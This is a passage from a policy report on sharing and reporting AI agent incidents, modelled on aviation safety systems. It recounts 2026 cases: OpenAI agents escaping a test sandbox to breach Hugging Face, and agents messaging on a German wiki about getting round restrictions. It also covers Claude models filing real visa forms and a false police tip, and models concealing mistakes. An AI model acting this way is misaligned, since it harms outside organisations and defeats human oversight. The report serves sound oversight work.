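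The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists what the FAA must find before it can protect information from disclosure. People must have provided the information voluntarily, it must concern safety or security, and releasing it must be likely to discourage people from providing more. Receiving the information must also help the FAA do its job, and keeping it secret must be consistent with that job. The FAA can still disclose protected information to correct a continuing danger or support a criminal investigation, and it can publish summaries without names to explain a rule change.

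Part 193 protects only what airlines submit to the government. Someone suing an airline can still ask a court for the airline's own copy, as happened after the Lexington crash. Similarly, an AI version would let a developer send its failure counts to a regulator without making them available to the press, but it would not protect the traces on the developer's own servers.

### The SAFE exchange

The most detailed plan for pooling information about AI failures is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the plan on 4 August 2026, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat, Hugging Face and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

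Axios lists three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- An AI system gains access to another organisation's system, or exploits it, without permission.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses. Krell expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it never makes the news. A company would have to report an incident whatever its intentions. Its staff's belief that the agent was attacking a simulation might explain the incident, but would not exempt the company from reporting it.

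All three kinds of event concern security. If a coding agent with permission to delete its user's folders deleted the wrong one, the incident would not clearly fall under any of them. Most ordinary mistakes that log analysis can find would therefore fall outside the exchange, unless members chose to report them as near misses.

Members would have to preserve an agent's prompts, traces and tool calls, along with the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* adds records of human intervention. Together, these records would give an investigator most of what they need to tell whether the agent or its instructions were at fault. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines.

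| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Staged deadlines make sense because a company rarely knows the cause of an incident in the first week, and would probably guess if it had to explain the cause within four days. The 30-day public report departs further from the aviation model. NASA removes anything that could identify a reporter before it publishes, whereas a SAFE member would describe its own failure in public while its lawyers were still preparing for a lawsuit. Members could therefore end up using the exception for legal constraints in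 most cases.

SAFE would study the reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that any company could reuse. These would help companies that never see a confidential report, including those too small to join.

#### Who would run it, and who would join

The draft calls for independent governance, with no single company or part of the industry in control. Government agencies could take part as observers without a vote over how SAFE operates. The draft describes how such a body should behave, but nobody has set one up. According to TinyFish, it still lacks an independent holder for the data, a settled governance structure and any legal protection for members. Airlines, by contrast, had MITRE and a signed agreement before they handed over their data.

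The lack of a legal safe harbour is the most serious weakness. TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that preserved every trace, as SAFE asks, would be assembling evidence that they could use against it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. But a SAFE report would often concern the member's own wrongdoing, whereas cybersecurity teams are used to sharing information mostly about somebody else's.

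Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft. Their models had caused the incidents that prompted it, and their servers hold traces from a large share of the world's agents. Without the two companies, SAFE could still receive reports from businesses that use their models, but those businesses do not know how OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models and often cannot see the models' full reasoning.

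SAFE still appears to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and there has been no public sign since that it has started accepting reports.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic do share some findings with their largest rivals, through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and it began with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes three categories of information that they may exchange:

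- **Vulnerabilities.** These include jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data.
- **Threats.** These concern people trying to steal or tamper with models, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

A company that receives such information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its monitors, designing tests or preparing for incidents. It may not use a rival's warning about a dangerous ability to build a better product. This resembles the ASIAS rule against commercial use, though a breach would be difficult to detect because an engineer who has read how a rival's model failed cannot forget it when designing a new model.

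The vulnerability category includes flaws that affect a model's "intended functionality", which might cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder, though all the examples are attacks. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the shared information would reach the teams able to act on it. It reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how large they were. The Forum hopes to bring in more developers and to explore sharing information with governments.

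The Forum also had to design the exchange to comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other. Companies that swapped prices, customer lists or release dates could be accused of colluding, but sharing lessons about failures carries much less risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Cases are more difficult when rivals also agree on what to do, for example if they all delay a product until they have fixed a fault. Compliance is easier if an independent body collects the data and publishes only combined results.

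### METR's redacted assessment

Secrecy causes more trouble when the public wants to check a company's safety for itself. The non-profit evaluator METR faced this problem when it studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which matters because a large acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them. The study concerned Anthropic's own research, not its customers' traces, but an outside reader of logs would face the same obstacle.

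METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of work. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and records of what AI agents had contributed. METR also interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

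In return for this access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

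Readers can still see that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They can check much less of what METR found about the future. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress within 12 months, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR was unsure of the finding because its view had changed several times as it received more detail. An outside expert might have spotted a bottleneck that METR missed, but could not see the analysis. METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

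Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

The second reason is serious, because a rival that learned which use of AI agents had doubled Anthropic's pace would very probably copy it. But both reasons justify redacting the same pages, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have redacted if safety had been its only concern.

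#### What METR could see that the public could not

The assessment also shows why limited access is much better than none. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR was able to compare it with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

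The public sentence was close to the private estimate but left out its uncertainty, which only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

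Companies can share findings with much less redaction than this. Earlier in 2026 METR studied whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence of how agents misbehave is perhaps less useful to a competitor than evidence of how a company does its research. That is encouraging for log analysis, which mostly produces evidence of misbehaviour.

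### Sharing less while proving more

A company can choose from several methods that lie between publishing its traces and asking people to take its word.

| Method | What leaves the company | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | The number of runs and of each type of failure | Whether a fault is common across the industry | Companies may count differently, or dishonestly |
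| Trusted third party | Detailed records, sent to one body | How companies compare, and what their failures have in common | A leak would expose every member |
| On-site inspection | The inspectors' conclusions | Whether a company's claims match its records | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Common test cases | Results on a shared set of tasks | How different systems handle the same situation | Tests cover only failures somebody has thought of |

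#### Counts

Suppose six companies' agents all use the same backup tool, which sometimes reports success before it has finished copying. If an agent then deletes the original, the file is lost. Each company sees two such cases a year in 10 million runs and treats them as bad luck. Together they have 12, all involving the same tool. The companies can find this pattern by exchanging a small table, as long as it records which tool was involved and not just the number of lost files.

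Companies can add up their failure counts without revealing them. Suppose three companies have had 4, 7 and 1 failures. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | −7 | 2 | 4 |
| Company B | 3 | 10 | −6 | 7 |
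| Company C | −5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total published | 7 | 7 | −2 | 12 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that total. The three totals add up to 12, the true number of failures, but none of them reveals any company's own count. Real systems use much larger random numbers. If A and B worked together, they could subtract their own counts from 12 and learn C's, so the method protects members better in a larger group. It doesn't stop a company from entering a false number.

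#### Third parties and inspectors

A third party can catch false numbers if it receives the underlying records, as MITRE does. But holding those records makes it an attractive target for thieves, and its staff could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few colleagues may see. METR's measures are meant mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems.

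With on-site inspection, the records stay at the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR may publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

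These terms are much stricter on Anthropic than those for the acceleration study, which let the company redact anything non-public. McCandlish says the two projects are separate. The new terms won't really be tested until METR wants to publish something that would embarrass Anthropic or help a rival. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on companies for access to their models.

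*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such inspections routine. It points out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. It suggests letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI model summarise it. The summaries would need checking, since Anthropic's own summaries of conversations have sometimes been exaggerated. The paper also proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. In the acceleration study, that would have let somebody other than METR and Anthropic judge the missing evidence.

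Brundage and colleagues describe a scheme with four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Several of its contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea. An inspection can go out of date within weeks if the company changes its model.

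#### Common test cases

Tests are the easiest findings to share because they need not contain any real user's data. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, as OpenAI reported that August. The models were already public, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased one. A rival's tests may cover failures that a company's own staff have overlooked. But once a developer has the tests, it can train its model to pass them, so an outside body should withhold some.

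Shared tests can also make counts comparable. Suppose two companies' agents each make 100 harmful deletions in 10 million runs. One company's monitor catches 90 of them and the other's catches 30, so the company with the worse monitor looks three times as safe. If both companies run their monitors on the same set of labelled traces, they can measure each monitor's recall, which is the share of harmful deletions it catches. Dividing each count by that recall gives 100 for both companies. The correction works only if the shared traces resemble each company's real work, and a bank's agents may fail in different ways from a clinic's.

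## How recent incidents came to light

Companies can share only the failures they know about. Three incidents in 2026 test how well logs and reporting rules uncover failures. OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, other OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, and an Anthropic model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. All three incidents began during the companies' own training or testing, not during customer use.

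| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 24 May to 2 July | May and August (accounts differ on the year) |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | A wiki moderator, on 2 June | Anthropic, while reviewing old transcripts |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | Apparently by 21 June | Some time after July |
| Whom the developer told first | Hugging Face, 20 July | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | US officials, 8 October |
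| Who made it public | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Outside researchers, 4 September | Anthropic, 9 October |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got out through an internal service for installing software. They then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online and searched Hugging Face's servers for material that would help them pass the test.

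According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through connections between security alerts that a language model had sorted. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The logs showed what the intruding AI agents had done but not whose they were, so Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement and the public.

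On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role in the break-in the next day.

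OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others through the internal software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff repaired the service and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

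OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors with this incident in mind, and the people who received the June alert let the test run. It may matter more that staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

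Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, studying the agents' behaviour. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how it missed the warnings.

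### The messages on a German wiki

DSEwiki, a site for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May. While working on timed research tasks, the agents left one another answers, links and advice on getting round their restrictions. A moderator started deleting the posts on 2 June. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and began creating backup copies when they noticed the deletions.

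Published counts of the posts differ. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 18,000 in all, about 17,000 of them on DSEwiki, based on figures from the researchers who uncovered the posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DSEwiki, which appears to be a mistake. The machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), gives "over 15,000" but also dates the start to 2023, so it is the least reliable of the three.

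The researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, had no access to OpenAI's logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, they looked for other agents on the open internet and asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent might be able to write to. The model's list included early wikis. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from DSEwiki's public edit history, which was in effect the agents' log. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud. This was strong circumstantial evidence of a link to OpenAI, though anybody could have chosen that name. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. The edit history did not show how the agents had chosen this wiki, but OpenAI's own traces might.

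Someone at OpenAI very probably knew about the wiki editing in June. On 21 June, visitors from the company's office network browsed the wiki as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a brief return in July. The public learned of the editing 75 days after that visit. Reuters, quoted by Willison, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI officials kept the matter quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, it also disputed the word "hacking".

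The Hugging Face incident was a security breach, so it went through the procedure for security incidents and became public within a day. OpenAI said it had filed the wiki episode under research. It had treated models that depart from their instructions as a subject for research publications, and nobody had a duty to warn the wiki's owner. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had found more affected sites within days.

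### Twenty visa applications

The visa applications came to light because OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts. Its first stage selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR independently investigate the security incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

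Anthropic then looked for less serious cases, in which a model had used a real website in ways nobody intended. In one, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form but could not use it, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies the site as the State Department's. The department processed none of the applications, and nobody had broken into its systems.

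Reports disagree on the dates of the 20 visa applications, so it is unclear how long Anthropic took to find them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. Depending on which is right, the State Department learned of most of them about 14 months or about two months after they were filed.

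In another case from the same review, on 18 July, a small Claude model that was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The site's spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only those nine days. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

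Long delays in reporting incidents were common in 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal. The article's author helps run a security company and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

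### OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI introduced a procedure for handling misalignment incidents in September. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that any employee may flag an incident to the safety and alignment teams. Investigators then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They place each case on one of three tracks.

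| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require warning outsiders or a broader safety review | None |

The company published six reports at the start, covering the previous six months. The reported behaviour included models writing their own instructions into task summaries, concealing mistakes, and uploading files to the internet so that they could cite them. Agents working together had also shared files without authorisation.

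OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such incidents happen. An incident becomes public this way only if staff notice and flag it and the company then chooses to publish it, so the six reports could cover most incidents or a tiny fraction of them.

The targets should speed up the simple cases. But the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about will often go on the track with no deadline, as the wiki posts probably would have. OpenAI also makes every decision itself, including whether a case is worth publishing.

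### What the law requires companies to report

Three sets of rules require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to a government. Each concentrates on serious harm.

| Rules | Events a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test of that behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
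| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar list | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

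The EU deadlines come from the code, which is voluntary, though both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. They start when the company learns that its model was involved.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) cites state officials who said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell short of California's threshold. The break-in injured nobody, so only the rule about deception could plausibly have applied. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, and a break-in of that size fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The wiki posts and visa applications caused no injury or serious damage, and probably fell outside all three sets of rules.

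Most near misses don't have to be reported either, because nearly every category of reportable incident requires harm that has already happened. California's rule on deception is the main exception, but it still requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, companies should mention related near misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss by itself. OpenAI could therefore watch its agents build a message board in May and June without having to report it to anyone.

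Matias and Zhang identify another gap in New York's law. The law selects models by how much money and computing power went into training them, so it can miss a cheaply trained model with access to powerful tools. They would instead consider how independently an agent works, where it operates and which tools it has.

A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would leave a similar gap in reporting. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only of a few grave events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they occur outside structured testing. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were in a structured test when they escaped, so the bill would not have required a report.

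### Federal plans in the United States

On 4 October the Trump administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence", created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. After Anthropic's disclosure, the force said that companies must immediately report incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the announcement included no way to check compliance and no penalty.

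Hoefer reports that the force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the reporting process. Clayton has said mandatory reporting is under consideration. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Clayton's deputy on the force, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims and has suggested independent auditors who report to company boards. The recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

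NIST, which develops technical standards, CISA, which works on civilian cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency published more detailed guidance on 16 October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Under its definitions, quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight of it or the operator's limits on its task. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

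These definitions would cover much more than the state laws do, because a control incident does not have to harm anyone or even affect anyone outside the company. The message board in OpenAI's systems would very probably qualify. The false murder tip is less certain. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, so its status depends on whether the model broke an implicit rule.

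The definitions also exclude agents that obey an attacker's hidden instructions, because somebody did instruct them. An investigator may need the full trace to tell whether an agent followed such instructions or acted without any, and a company would have to classify the incident before knowing its cause.

Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that reveal tampering and find the root cause. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that they should also share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. NIST also plans to revise its general advice on logging and incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. TechRadar mainly complains that the October document addresses the companies that run the agents and offers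 little to the organisations those agents break into.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

In September, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published seven recommendations for state and EU rules. The table pairs each recommendation with a weakness that the year's incidents exposed.

| Recommendation | Weakness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing an internal service weeks before the break-in |
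| Cover training, testing and internal use | All three incidents began there |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The outside review of the break-in excluded OpenAI's own response |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face could not identify its attacker |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic could search old transcripts only because it still had them |
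| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Honest accounts can become evidence in court |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The companies wrote their own plans, and no agency has a clear duty to check them |

The most serious objection to compulsory reports is that they discourage candour. Hoefer observes that a useful report explains which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, a non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the company calls the case meritless. If the law required a report on every near miss, lawyers might reduce "we saw the message board in June and let the test continue" to "staff identified unusual network activity".

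Voluntary reporting has not been reliably candid either. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings is unusually frank, but it came after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki posts until outsiders found them. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory rules. Secrecy also gives companies less legal protection than they might hope, because the evidence exists even if nobody writes a report. The law firm Steptoe suggests that even the notes agents leave for one another could matter in litigation.

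GovAI's safe harbour is meant to address the objection about candour, but it would excuse companies, unlike Denmark's immunity, which covers pilots and controllers. A narrower rule could prevent plaintiffs from using the report as evidence in court but leave the company liable for any harm they prove from other evidence.

The volume of reports is a practical problem. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and even if only one in 10,000 contained a near miss, one company would have 920 reports to file. A regulator could ask for full reports on a few dangerous kinds of near miss and simple counts of the rest. Those counts would mean little without agreed definitions, and Matias and Zhang warn that no standards yet exist for describing AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They also argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and want the state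 to make filing reports less burdensome.

A reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found the visa applications because it chose to search its old transcripts, and it then faced public criticism and a warning from the White House over what it found. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and missed no deadline. GovAI's fifth recommendation would stop companies from deleting the evidence, but none of its seven recommendations expressly requires anyone to read it. European airlines have to analyse their flight data as well as record it.

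## Turning findings into evidence of safety

An AI company that analyses its agents' logs still has to decide whether to keep running the agents the same way, just as an airline does with its flights. The findings alone are not enough to make that decision, because a low failure count may only mean that the monitor misses failures.

In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers connect findings to decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this coding agent destroys files the user needs in fewer than one run in a million". The evidence might be test results or counts from logs. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

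How much a log finding weakens a safety claim depends on the claim. One harmful deletion in ten million runs is consistent with a claim that such deletions are rare, but a single trace of the agent deleting something outside its own folder disproves a claim that it cannot do so.

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that a model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the best humans can, and tests suggested that Gemini could not do both. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they object that the case never defines severe harm and doesn't make clear whether the "internal deployment" it covers means use by a few research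 teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also questioned the assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, even though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it, and logs are the obvious place to look for that behaviour.

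### From a claim to a check

The National Academies suggest monitoring the assumptions engineers relied on when they designed a system. Their example is a tilt-rotor aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and then swings its rotors forward. Under proposed rules, the manufacturer must show that the pilot has enough control at every stage as the rotors move. The manufacturer needs instruments to show this, and the operator can keep using them once the aircraft is in service.

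GAO's *Efforts to Implement Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an airline that went through most of the cycle. Its flight data confirmed that aircraft were descending too fast towards one runway far more often than elsewhere. The airline investigated and concluded that air traffic control's approach began too high. It told the FAA, and the approach was changed. The GAO adds that an airline should keep watching the trend after a correction to see whether it worked.

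A bank could manage its coding agent in the same way.

| Step | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Claim | States that harmful deletions happen in fewer than one run in a million |
| Measure | Counts confirmed harmful deletions, and also how often the agent broadens a delete command after a narrow one fails |
| Limit | Allows no harmful deletions and fewer than 34 broadened commands a week |
| Alert | Notifies a named engineer who has the power to pause the agent |
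| Fix | Restricts the agent to deleting folders that the user has named |
| Check | Replays the old failures, tries new ones, and watches both counts after release |

The bank counts broadened commands because harmful deletions are too rare to give early warning. If one run in a million caused a harmful deletion, a bank with 100,000 runs a week would expect one about every ten weeks. If the agent normally broadens 20 commands a week, the count would reach 34 or more by chance in only about one week in 370, so an alert at that level deserves attention. An alert set at 25 would go off by chance about one week in six, and the engineer would soon ignore it.

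An organisation can detect a problem and still not act on it. US rules require airlines to correct the problems that their safety monitoring reveals, but members of the National Academies' committee had seen organisations collect and analyse all the required data without making any visible change. The committee suggests tracking how many changes an organisation makes in response to reports. Very few changes suggest that nobody is using the findings, while a great many may mean that procedures change too often for staff to keep up.

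### Checking that a fix worked

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model in 2026 covers the whole cycle, including the last step. In one internal test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, although the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results on GitHub.

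After this and similar incidents, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to retain them. It then tested its new monitor, which covers whole runs, by replaying a small set of past failures. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before.

The replay is good evidence that the safeguards would help if the same situations arose again. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published numbers. Repeating the replay would also help, because the model may have behaved well in a single run by chance. If a model misbehaves in half of all replays without the fix, five good replays in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the fix had no effect.

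OpenAI judged the actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity, but that judgement is open to question. In one case, the model's commands kept freezing, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. In aviation this would count as a near miss, and an airline would consider what could have happened as well as what did.

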